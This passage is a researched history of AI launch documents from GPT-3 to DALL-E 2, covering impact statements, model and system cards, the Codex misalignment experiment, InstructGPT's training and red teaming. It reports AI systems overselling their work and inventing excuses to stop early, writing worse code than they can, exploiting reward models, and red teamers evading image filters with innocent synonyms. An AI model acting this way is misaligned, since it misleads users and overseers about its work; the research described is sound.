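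*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, suggests that some of these problems might come from the training objective, which gives every token equal weight regardless of its importance. It also suggests that useful systems, such as virtual assistants, should perhaps pursue goals instead of merely predicting text. The possible remedies it lists include learning the objective from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and each attempt is scored. OpenAI was already trying this on a small scale. In September 2020 it published *Model Card* (2020) for a summarisation model with 1.3 billion parameters, which describes training with human feedback as a way to optimise an objective "better aligned with the goals of the task".

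Brown and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI trained GPT-3 to do one thing and that users want another, which comes close to describing misalignment. But they treated the mismatch as a limit on performance, and their broader-impacts section does not list it as a risk.

The experiments in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" include examples of the gap between what GPT-3 could do and what it did. Given only the first sentence of a news story, GPT-3 often treated it as a tweet and wrote replies. With three sample articles in the prompt, it reliably wrote news. Three articles can hardly have taught it to do this, so it must already have had the ability.

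Other cases are less clear. When Brown and colleagues inserted random punctuation between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the word 67% of the time after seeing examples, but only 8% of the time from an instruction alone. The examples may have helped it recognise a task it could already do, in which case the 8% understates its ability, or it may have lacked the ability until it learned the task from them. Brown and colleagues did not know which explanation was right in general, but they suspected that GPT-3 learned artificial puzzles like this one on the spot.

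### How GPT-3's section compared with others

GPT-3's broader-impacts section was 4,337 words long, the longest in any paper accepted at NeurIPS 2020. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that they averaged 169 words, while those in the other papers on language processing averaged 223. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by stating that the requirement for a statement did not apply.

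OpenAI also put unusual effort into GPT-3's broader-impacts section, assigning particular authors to the bias tests, the threat analysis and the experiments with human readers. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, most researchers had spent less than two hours on their statements. Most statements could not have reported comparable experiments, because researchers had written a paragraph after finishing their research.

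Broader-impact statements generally dwelt more on benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement, though they regard such counts as a crude measure. Brown and colleagues dwelt more on harms, but they left out privacy, which was the most common single word for a specific concern across all the statements. GPT-2 had been able to recite the Gettysburg Address from its training data, so there was reason to ask whether GPT-3 could reveal someone's home address or medical history. Brown and colleagues did search for overlaps between the training data and their tests, but they did so to find out whether memorised answers had inflated the scores.

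The NeurIPS reviewers of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) liked its broader-impacts section. In the published reviews, one wrote that the section could make a great paper by itself. Another wanted more of it moved into the main text, and pointed out that only a few large laboratories could reproduce the work. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards.

GPT-3's broader-impacts section is only weak evidence that the NeurIPS rule worked, since OpenAI had published a similar analysis of GPT-2 in 2019, when no conference required it. The short statements in other papers are better evidence of what the rule achieved by itself. Ashurst and colleagues blame the lack of guidance and incentives for many of the weak statements, and think one year was too short to judge the idea. In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on which authors report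 whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society.

### The API of June 2020

OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020, two weeks after publishing the GPT-3 paper. It was the company's first commercial product, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*. The API gave access to models in the GPT-3 family, at first through a free private trial for selected users. These included Reddit, the study website Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute.

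OpenAI said it chose an API partly to earn revenue and control misuse, and partly because such models are expensive to run. Only big companies could have run a model as large as GPT-3 themselves, so publishing the weights would have done little for small businesses. But this does not explain why OpenAI could not have offered both the weights and an API.

How open-ended an application was mattered in OpenAI's reviews. A program that lets anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt is especially easy to misuse. Someone who wants two hundred angry reviews of a rival's restaurant, for example, could get them much more easily from an unrestricted text box than from a program that only expands a company's job listings. To reduce the risk, OpenAI suggested measures such as having a person check the output, filtering it, limiting its length or restricting it to certain topics. OpenAI also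 promised to cut off customers whose applications caused or were intended to cause harm, including through harassment, spam or astroturfing.

### From withholding a model to selling one

Several journalists noticed the contrast with 2019. A *Wired* report, reposted by beSpacific as *OpenAI's Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020), described the company's new message as "Pay us to put it to work in your business". The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened with OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold its text generator for fear of misuse. TechTalks saw clear signs that OpenAI was becoming, at least in part, a product company.

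OpenAI answered the apparent contradiction by saying that it could not take back published weights, but could approve the API's customers and cut them off. It would begin with a few users and admit more over time. On this view, the form of access was the relevant difference between the two releases, and the model's size was a reason to keep the weights private. This was consistent with OpenAI's position in 2019, when it had objected to publishing GPT-2's weights but not to people using the model.

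In its 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI recalled that the absence of significant misuse of GPT-2 had given it the confidence to publish the model's full weights. It also described GPT-3 as much more capable than any earlier language model "on every benchmark". Brown and colleagues had been more modest in the GPT-3 paper, reporting that the model only occasionally surpassed the best fine-tuned models.

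OpenAI also had a financial motive. In March 2019 it had created a profit-making company with a cap on investors' returns, and that July Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion. Dale cites an estimate that the computation for one training run of GPT-3 cost $4.6 million. In September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. An API served both profit and control, so the decision to offer one isn't evidence of which mattered more to the company.

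The high cost also strengthened the case for withholding the weights. Howard had estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost $100,000 or less, but copying GPT-3 would cost several million dollars, which far fewer groups could afford. Withholding the weights was therefore likely to keep the model out of other hands for longer.

Dale thought that OpenAI took responsible release seriously, but he doubted that its reviews would be enough. He accepted uses in which a person checks the text, such as drafting emails or advertisements. He was more worried about programs that answer questions, because someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell whether GPT-3 is right. FitnessAI, an application built on GPT-3, was already answering questions about fitness, and Dale could not see how anyone could rule out a wrong answer causing an injury. He proposed a rule that GPT-3 is a poor fit for any use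 where the truth of the output matters, though he suspected the rule "might not go down well with Marketing".

OpenAI had stated nearly the same rule in the GPT-2 model card, where it declined to support uses that require the text to be true. The API's review questions covered misuse, risk and open-endedness. OpenAI could use them to reject a dangerous medical-advice app, but they left each decision to the company's judgement, and outsiders could not see how it decided.

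The API also limited independent research. In September 2020, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic access programme and was admitting very few, giving priority to work on fairness and representation. It kept a waiting list for the API until November 2021, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). OpenAI later wrote in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse of the API often took different forms from those it had feared most.

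### The model card of September 2020

GPT-3 had no model card when the API opened. A 3 June copy of the paper's public repository, OpenAI's *GPT-3* (2020), lists sample texts and training-data statistics but no card. OpenAI had added one by 18 September. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted a card to accompany every release, but the API's first users had to rely on OpenAI's website and the paper, which was more than 60 pages long.

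The company also changed its public description of bias. In June it wrote that biases "will appear on occasion" in the models' text, as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. In the version of 18 September, it referred readers to the paper and the card and wrote that the biases "will be reflected in generated text". The later wording fits the evidence better, because a male lean in 83% of occupations is a general tendency, even if it is not visible in every sentence.

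A model card on GPT-3 alone could document only part of what an API customer was using. The API's safety also depended on OpenAI's reviews and monitoring and on the restrictions built into each application, which the model card format does not cover.

### The workshop of October 2020

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford University and elsewhere met to discuss GPT-3. Tamkin and colleagues (2021) summarised the discussion in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. The paper reports the participants' opinions and no new tests, but it covers some questions that Brown and colleagues had left open.

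Participants discussed what it would mean to fix a model's biases. They pointed out that appropriate language depends on the situation, and that a general-purpose model is used in many different situations. A novelist may need a bigoted character whose lines would be unacceptable in a customer-service program. One participant argued that every dataset has some bias, so developers should aim to reduce harmful biases according to stated ethical or legal standards. Suggested methods included changing the training data, fine-tuning on chosen texts, filtering the output with another model, and running a wider range of bias tests before deployment.

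Participants also thought a leading developer might control access to such a model for only six to nine months before others reproduced its results. After that, the API's restrictions would protect the public only if the next developer adopted similar ones, so participants wanted the leaders to use their head start to establish norms.

Participants treated the training objective as a question of human values as well as performance. One remarked that some language models treat all words alike, whereas people care much more about getting someone's age wrong than about misplacing a preposition. Brown and colleagues had described the same defect in their limitations section. Others emphasised factual accuracy and the need for better ways to get systems that act in the world to do what people want. They hoped other disciplines would help clarify what "human values" means, because individuals and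 communities differ so much. A developer that trains a model on human judgements, as OpenAI had done with its summarisation model, has to decide whose judgements to use.

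## Codex, Gopher and InstructGPT: misalignment enters launch documents, 2021 to early 2022

In July 2021, OpenAI published *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), a paper on Codex, a language model that writes computer programs. The paper treated the mismatch between a model's training and its users' wishes as a safety risk, whereas Brown and colleagues had treated it as a limit on GPT-3's performance. It discussed misalignment under its own heading, with a definition and an experiment.

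OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. A descendant of Codex powers GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. To measure Codex's ability, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 small programming problems, called HumanEval. Each problem describes a function (a short program that takes an input and returns a result) for the model to write, and about eight tests check whether the answer works. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none.

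Code makes misalignment easier to study than open-ended prose does, because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

### The hazard analysis

The paper's hazard analysis, a structured list of what could go wrong with a system, has eight headings:

| Heading | Main concern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Users accept code that looks right but isn't | Argument only |
| Misalignment | Codex writes worse code than it can | An experiment with buggy prompts |
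| Bias and representation | Code and comments contain stereotypes | Bias probes |
| Economic and labor market impacts | Effects on programmers' work and on which software packages they use | Mostly argument, with a small count of suggested packages |
| Security implications | Insecure code and help for criminals | About 30,000 samples of encryption code, and trials of malicious uses |
| Environmental impacts | Energy for training and use | A rough estimate of the computation |
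| Legal implications | Copying of other people's code | A study that found matches with training data in under 0.1% of outputs |
| Risk mitigation | Documentation, code review, filters and limits on API use | Proposals without tests |

Chen and colleagues analysed their research models and warned that their paper did not fully describe any product's safety features, so Copilot users couldn't learn from it which filters the product had. A year later, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) set out the hazard analysis method separately in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. They based it partly on assessing how complex a request the model could carry out compared with a person.

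Codex's limited ability made some hazards unlikely. When Chen and colleagues chained simple steps in one request, such as putting a text into lower case and then removing every third letter, each extra step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three. They concluded that Codex was unlikely to build a complex offensive system by itself.

Chen and colleagues also tested Codex for several kinds of misuse. It struggled to write the malicious inputs that attackers use against databases, but it easily wrote a program that encrypts every file in a folder, which could form part of ransomware. It was worse at finding security flaws than even rudimentary scanning software. The researchers judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware, though they expected more powerful models to need further study. They gave no success rates for these trials, so the results can't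 serve as a baseline for later models.

The bias probes revealed a kind of harmful output that earlier documents had not covered. When Chen and colleagues typed the opening of a function called "race", Codex often wrote code that sorted people into a few mutually exclusive categories, in some cases only "white", "black" and "none". A programmer who accepted the suggestion would build those categories into a product. In comments about religion, Codex associated Islam with violence and terrorism more often than it did other religions, much as GPT-3 had.

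### Telling "cannot" from "does not"

Researchers had often defined an aligned model as one that intends to do what its user wants. Chen and colleagues thought it unclear whether a language model has intentions at all, so they looked for conditions they could test. Suppose a user would prefer output A, and the model produces output B. They count the model as misaligned if it meets two conditions:

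1. It is capable of producing A.
2. It is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B.

A model that fails the first condition is merely incompetent. "Capable" includes hidden ability, for which Chen and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence. One is that the model does the task after an intervention that draws out an existing ability instead of adding a new one, such as a better prompt, fine-tuning on far less data than the original training, or a direct change to the model's internals. The other is that the model succeeds at a second task that depends on the first. A model that can do long multiplication, for instance, must be able to add.

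The second condition is there because some users want bugs, such as a teacher who asks for faulty code for her students to correct. If the prompt doesn't indicate whether the user wants bugs, an unwanted bug may reflect missing information rather than misalignment.

Chen and colleagues offered these conditions as sufficient evidence of misalignment, not as a complete definition. They acknowledged that the conditions had problems but did not specify them. "Far less data" is not an exact limit, for example. A model can learn something new from far less data than it was originally trained on, and a developer might mistake this for something the model could already do.

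### The experiment with buggy prompts

The experiment resembles the example of the hurried question about cooked rice, with bugs in place of spelling mistakes. Chen and colleagues took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each. Most of these programs ran without an error message but gave some wrong answers. One was meant to list the planets between any two others. It worked for Mercury and Uranus, but for Earth and Mercury it returned nothing instead of Venus, because it only worked when the inner planet was named first. In another, one wrong letter made the program sort the letters of a whole sentence instead of the letters within each word.

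Chen and colleagues then had Codex models of different sizes solve 158 problems under three conditions:

- after three other problems with correct solutions
- after three other problems with subtly buggy solutions
- with no examples

The researchers drew the examples at random from the 30 problems and never included the one Codex had to solve. In some prompts, they added an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

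Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. With no examples, Codex still did significantly worse than it was capable of, which matters because ordinary users rarely start with three correct programs.

Codex did better after correct examples, which is good evidence for the first condition because the model and the problems were the same. The evidence for the second is weaker, because Chen and colleagues assumed without testing that they could easily fine-tune Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code. The assumption is reasonable, since the instruction did improve the code slightly.

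Another explanation is that the buggy examples made Codex unable to write good code, in which case the experiment would show fragility instead of misalignment. Chen and colleagues considered this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common mistakes, such as counting one step too many. They could have checked by briefly fine-tuning a copy of Codex to write correct code after buggy examples. If a little training had been enough, Codex would probably have had the ability already.

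The effect of model size is also hard to interpret. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the paper in his *Alignment Newsletter*, suggested that larger models are better at picking up the connection between earlier bugs and later ones. But larger models also solve more problems to begin with, so they have more successes to lose. In the ordinary HumanEval test, a Codex model with 12 million parameters solved 2% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 28.8% for the largest. If buggy examples made every model fail a quarter of the problems it would otherwise solve, the gap between scores with and without those examples would be half a percentage point for the small model and about seven points for the largest. A widening gap shows that the behaviour harms users more as models improve, but it doesn't prove that larger models imitate bugs more strongly.

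Chen and colleagues also applied the idea of misalignment to insecure code. When they asked Codex to set up encryption, it frequently chose settings that experts reject, such as keys that are too short. Larger models were not reliably better, which the researchers took as a sign of misalignment. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with bugs, because their own definition requires showing that the model could have done better in the same situation, and the lack of a trend with size doesn't show that. They could have tested this by repeating the prompts with a request for secure settings.

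### Is it misalignment if the training worked?

OpenAI trained Codex to predict what comes next in files from GitHub, where buggy code often follows buggy code. A model that adds more bugs to buggy code is therefore doing what it was trained to do. For this reason, a commenter on Shah's newsletter called the behaviour intended rather than misaligned. On that view, a programmer who gets bad code has given the model the wrong prompt.

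Chen and colleagues agree with this account of the training, writing that it is more accurate to describe Codex as "trying" to match its training data than as "trying" to help. But they define misalignment by comparing the model's output with what the user wants, regardless of the training objective. The objection therefore explains how the misalignment arose but doesn't show that there is none. Shah replied similarly that he cared whether the model solved his problem, not what it was trained to do. He pointed out that researchers already called systems misaligned when they maximised a badly chosen score, though these too do what their training rewards. The commenter accepted those cases and saw little real disagreement left.

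The objection does count against a stronger reading of the paper, in which Codex had a goal of its own. Chen and colleagues wrote that a misaligned system "chooses" not to do the task, but they used the word informally and put it in quotation marks. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Codex had such a goal, since the results would be the same if it only continued patterns.

Asking Codex for correct code barely helped, which suggests that the problem came from its training and that better instructions for users would not have solved it. The remedies that Chen and colleagues proposed also target training. A developer could remove buggy code from the training data, label the data by quality and then ask the model for the best kind, or fine-tune the model on people's judgements of its code. Chen and colleagues published their test data and hoped that measuring alignment would become standard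 practice.

### Stronger models and trusting users

Chen and colleagues expected misalignment like this to do little harm in 2021 but to become more dangerous and harder to remove as models improved. They inferred from the trend with model size that the misalignment would probably persist, and might get worse, with more data, parameters and training. They also described a more serious possibility, that a highly capable model trained on users' approval might write code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful.

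The experiment supports the first forecast much better than the second, more serious one, because it tested models trained to predict text and the second forecast involves a different kind of training. The reasoning behind the second is still plausible, since a reward based on whether code looks right to a person can favour appearance over correctness. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a milder problem in 2026. Its author had seen AI systems, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, oversell their work and make up nonsensical excuses for stopping early. This is based on one person's experience and the impressions of others, and the author notes that an unusual way of using the models probably makes such behaviour more common or more visible.

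Over-reliance, the first heading of the hazard analysis, doesn't fit neatly into misuse, harmful output or misalignment. The user means no harm, and the code may be wrong because the model is misaligned or because it lacks the ability. Chen and colleagues worried most about beginners, who are less likely to notice when a plausible suggestion doesn't do what they intended. They also thought over-reliance might become harder to prevent as models improve, because people tend to trust a machine that is usually right (automation bias).

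Chen and colleagues did not know what would reliably keep users vigilant. They called for research on different interfaces, tasks and levels of experience, but did none themselves. Their experiment suggests one way over-reliance could compound misalignment. If a beginner accepts a suggestion with a subtle bug, the bug stays in the file, becomes part of the prompt for the next suggestion, and makes that suggestion worse.

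### Gopher and a list of 21 risks

In December 2021, DeepMind published a paper on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, together with a model card. The paper, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), measures two kinds of harmful output, toxicity and distributional bias. Distributional bias means differences between groups that become visible only over many samples. The paper also covers how to turn Gopher into a conversational partner through prompting or fine-tuning.

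DeepMind put its broader discussion of risk in a companion paper. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) lists 21 established or anticipated risks in six areas:

1. discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
2. leaks of private or dangerous information
3. misinformation
4. malicious use
5. harms from conversation with a human-like system
6. effects on jobs, access and the environment

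The first area includes stereotypes, hateful language, and models that work worse for some social groups. The companion paper traces these risks largely to the choice of training text. Gopher's toxicity and bias tests belong to this area. DeepMind merely listed malicious use. Misalignment is not one of the six areas.

The list is broader than the Codex hazard analysis and draws on research in computer science, linguistics and the social sciences. It concerns language models in general, so a developer could use it to decide what to test, but a business considering Gopher would learn little from it about how often the model causes any of the 21 harms.

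### InstructGPT

OpenAI gave misalignment as its reason for building InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. The company made it the default on its API on 27 January 2022. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called this the first use of its alignment research in its product. OpenAI also published a model card. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the details in March and called the usual training objective misaligned, because predicting the next word on a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

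OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers. They first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, many of them from API customers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The labellers then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each prompt. From the rankings, OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a labeller would prefer:

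$$P(\text{labeller prefers A to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A difference of 2, for example, means an 88% chance that the labeller prefers A. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the earlier version. Without such a penalty, a model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

This fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of GPT-3's original training, so OpenAI described it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. If that is right, GPT-3 was misaligned in the Codex paper's sense, because a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to make it do what it had been failing to do.

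Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A separate group of labellers, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. These results are strong evidence that InstructGPT was more useful, but they don't measure how much misalignment remained, because Ouyang and colleagues did not measure what the model was capable of on each prompt.

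The gains in truthfulness were less clear. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Elsewhere in the paper, they called the improvement in human ratings small and thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that automatic scoring had overstated it.

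To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue sentences, many of them deliberately offensive, and scored the results with Jigsaw's Perspective API. The average scores for the largest models, where lower is better, were:

| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

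InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful output, and it was much more toxic when the prompt asked for abuse. Training had made it more likely to follow instructions, which reduces misalignment with the user but can increase misuse. For example, it would be more helpful than GPT-3 to someone who wanted two hundred angry reviews of a rival's restaurant. InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

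Ouyang and colleagues also gave examples of remaining faults. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT generated several theories. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that nobody could predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected that this hedging arose partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. If so, training on approval had introduced a new fault while correcting others, a harmless version of the danger that Chen and colleagues had forecast.

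Ouyang and colleagues discussed other risks without testing them. They warned that models that follow instructions well could make convincing misinformation easier to produce, and that alignment failures could have more severe consequences in safety-critical settings. They advised using the models with great care, or not at all, in areas such as medical diagnosis, credit decisions and law enforcement.

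The InstructGPT paper describes the model's tendency to follow instructions even when the result could cause harm as perhaps its greatest limitation. OpenAI had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training and left it to later research to make the model reliably refuse harmful requests. In the meantime, OpenAI relied on reviewing applications, filtering output and monitoring for misuse. The paper tests none of these safeguards, although customers used the model only with them in place.

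## The first system cards: Instagram ranking and DALL-E 2, 2022

On 23 February 2022, four weeks after OpenAI made InstructGPT its default, Meta published a prototype of what it called a system card, a document meant to cover a whole system, including the parts around its models. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that predicts what an image shows. Meta might use it to flag harmful posts or to choose which posts to recommend. The model card would be nearly the same for both uses, but the consequences of a mistake would differ.

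A classifier might mistake 2% of harmless beach photographs for nudity. In a recommender, those photographs reach fewer people, and their owners may never notice. In a moderation system that deletes posts automatically, the owners lose them. If a person reviews each case first, most of the photographs stay up. A model card should report the 2% error rate, but readers can't judge the harm without knowing what the rest of the system does with the classifier's output.

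*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, the accompanying paper from Meta by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, adds that one model often takes another's output as its input, so a document on either alone misses how they depend on each other. The paper's system card opens with an overview page that gives the system's purpose, authors and version, along with a diagram of its components. From there, readers can open each model's card or a summary of how other parts, such as human review, perform. They can also follow a real input through the system step by step, and change it to see how the result changes.

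### What the Instagram card showed

Meta's pilot covered feed ranking on Instagram. The system takes unseen posts from accounts a person follows and orders them by how likely the person is to be interested. The card outlined the models involved and how they use a person's history, preferences and settings. Instagram was a convenient place to start because one of its teams had already introduced model cards.

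Neither the announcement nor the paper measures any risks. Procope and colleagues leave fairness, robustness and accountability to future work, and their worked example is a fictional ranking system. A user could learn from such a card why one post appeared above another, but not whether the system shows some groups' posts to fewer people or how often it promotes abusive ones. Meta was trying to explain its product to ordinary users, and the card should be judged mainly on how well it does that. The card was not strictly a launch document, because Instagram had been ranking posts for years.

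Meta acknowledged several practical difficulties. Its systems change constantly, and it tries out new versions on some users, so a card may not describe what a particular reader sees. Simplifying a technical explanation can make it wrong, and sometimes changing a single word is enough. A detailed description could also help someone attack the system, so Procope and colleagues suggested giving different readers different amounts of detail. They noted that people still had to write and update most of each card.

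In March 2022, Gursoy and Kakadiaris of the University of Houston used the same name for a different document. Their paper, *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (2022), proposed a scorecard for formal audits of systems that help decide, for example, who gets credit or who stays in jail before trial. The scorecard has 56 criteria in a four-by-four grid. The rows are data, model, code and system, and the columns are development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. They based the criteria on a review of earlier research and a focus group of experts.

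They were concerned that people can no longer challenge such decisions. In 1978, prosecutors in Harris County, Texas, scored defendants with seven questions, such as whether they had a telephone at home. A defence lawyer could understand that scale and dispute it in court, which is much harder when a program combines hundreds of features. An audit against a fixed list also stops a developer from leaving out topics it would prefer not to discuss. Meta's format lets the developer choose what to include, as did the document OpenAI published a few weeks later, although OpenAI used its document to describe risks.

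### DALL-E 2 and its safeguards

On 6 April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, and published an accompanying document called *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*. The file on GitHub is named system-card.md, although the title doesn't include the words "system card", and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to it as a predecessor. The term was new enough that Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) called the document a model card.

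OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images. The New York Times' *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022) describes two steps in generating an image. One neural network turns the user's description into key features that the picture might include, such as the edge of a trumpet. A second, called a diffusion model, then generates the pixels. Users can also upload a photograph, erase part of it and describe what should go there instead. Editing raises its own risks, because the user can start from a picture of a real person.

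Most of the safeguards were outside the model. The table combines those described by the Times, on the product page OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, and in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a later study of how companies' choices affect the misuse of image and video generators:

| Stage | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the data |
| Request | Filters rejected prompts and uploaded images that might break the rules |
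| Result | Filters checked the generated images, and each image carried a watermark in the corner |
| Use | A content policy, automated and human monitoring, and suspension of accounts |
| Access | Approved users only, with the weights kept on OpenAI's servers |

At first about 400 people had access to DALL-E 2, for non-commercial use only. Vox describes them as OpenAI employees and board members, along with academics and artists chosen by the company. NPR's reporters could make 50 images a day, according to a story carried by Michigan Public (2022). OpenAI set that limit to reduce the load on its servers, but it would also have slowed down anyone who wanted thousands of fake photographs.

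The filters sometimes blocked harmless requests. During a demonstration for the Times, DALL-E 2 rejected a request for "a pig with the head of a sheep", probably because the words "pig" and "head" together set off a filter against bullying. A stricter filter catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless requests. To judge whether OpenAI had struck a sensible balance, a reader would need to know how often the filters missed abuse and how often they blocked harmless requests, as in the confusion matrices that Mitchell and colleagues had recommended for model cards.

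### What the red team could test

From February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to "red team" DALL-E 2, or deliberately look for its flaws, often by thinking like an attacker. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, date the company's use of outside red teams from this launch. They explain that people are especially useful when a product offers a new kind of interaction, such as DALL-E 2's photo editing, because no reliable test exists yet and developers don't have enough experience to know what a good one would measure.

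The researchers examined the model's images and also tried to get past its safeguards. They found that some prompts for sexual content got past the filters by using innocent words for things that look similar. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI then strengthened its defences before deploying the system. The company did not report how often such prompts worked before or after the change.

One of the red teamers' main recommendations was to limit the release to trusted users at first, and OpenAI did so. This is the clearest case in which the testing affected the outcome. The partners' reports on GPT-2 in 2019 had no visible effect on that model's release.

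The 23 researchers had to leave a lot unexamined. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that most of the assessment had covered earlier models, since DALL-E 2 had only recently finished training. Ahmad and colleagues note that testing before deployment also cannot show how well a company will detect and respond to abuse by real users.

A small team can also miss rare faults. Suppose each of the 23 had made 500 ordinary requests, 11,500 in all. A fault that appears in one request out of 10,000 would have turned up about once on average, with roughly a one in three chance of not appearing at all. In 3 million requests it would appear about 300 times. Red teamers do better than ordinary requests would because they look where they expect trouble, but this also means their results can't show how often ordinary users will meet a fault.

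Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts make a risk assessment more trustworthy by reducing conflicts of interest. This is only partly true of DALL-E 2, because OpenAI chose the testers, decided which versions they saw and wrote up their findings.

### The card's findings

In *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter issue from the time of the launch, Fawzi lists the card's six areas of risk: explicit content, bias, harassment, disinformation and misinformation, economic effects, and copyright and trademarks.

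**Explicit content.** This heading covers both misuse and harmful output. Some users would try to get sexual or violent images past the filters, which the red team had shown was possible. Others might get such images without asking. OpenAI called this "spurious content" and gave the example of a model that draws real guns when someone asks for toys. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project to collect such failures from the public, notes that OpenAI admitted its testing in this area was limited and that much more red teaming was needed.

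The toy gun example might also be misalignment. If the model can draw a toy gun and the prompt makes clear that the user wants one, drawing a real gun meets both conditions that Chen and colleagues had set for misalignment in Codex nine months earlier. OpenAI could have tested this by rewording the request, but it classified the example by what the image contained.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that researchers later got some sexual content past DALL-E 2's filters, but it found no evidence that anyone had successfully used the system on a large scale to make intimate images of real people. This is a good sign for the safeguards as a whole, though people who make such images have reason to hide their source. The finding doesn't show which safeguard mattered most. Keeping the weights private may have done more than the filters, because someone with the weights could have removed the filters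 and trained the model further on sexual images.

DALL-E 2 mostly produced pictures of men when asked for a builder or a chief executive, and pictures of women when asked for a flight attendant. Vox reproduced the system card's images of lawyers and flight attendants. Bias is harder to avoid in pictures than in text. GPT-3 could write a paragraph about a lawyer without mentioning the lawyer's sex or race, but a realistic picture has to show a particular person.

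A few sheets of images are enough to show a strong bias for one prompt. If a developer generates ten pictures of a builder and all ten show men, the model very probably produces men more than 74% of the time for that prompt. Such examples don't show how many occupations have the same problem, which OpenAI had measured for GPT-3, or how the images compare with the actual share of men in those jobs.

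OpenAI was concerned that people could use DALL-E 2's editing function for harassment, for example by adding or removing religious clothing in someone's photograph, or by showing a married person holding hands with a stranger. Nothing in such an image is offensive by itself. The harm depends on who is in the picture and who sees it, which a filter can't determine from the image alone.

In a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces, OpenAI wrote that without enough safeguards, models like DALL-E 2 could generate "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content" and affect how much people trust images in general. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the Times that disinformation already existed online and that the worry was its scale. OpenAI had tested whether readers could recognise articles written by GPT-3, but the card reports no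 similar test for DALL-E 2's images, so it gives little idea of how many people they would have fooled.

**Economic effects and copyright.** DALL-E 2 might help designers work faster or take work away from them. It could also draw trademarked logos and copyrighted characters. OpenAI described several ways it might handle such images, including filters and agreements with the owners, but didn't commit to any of them.

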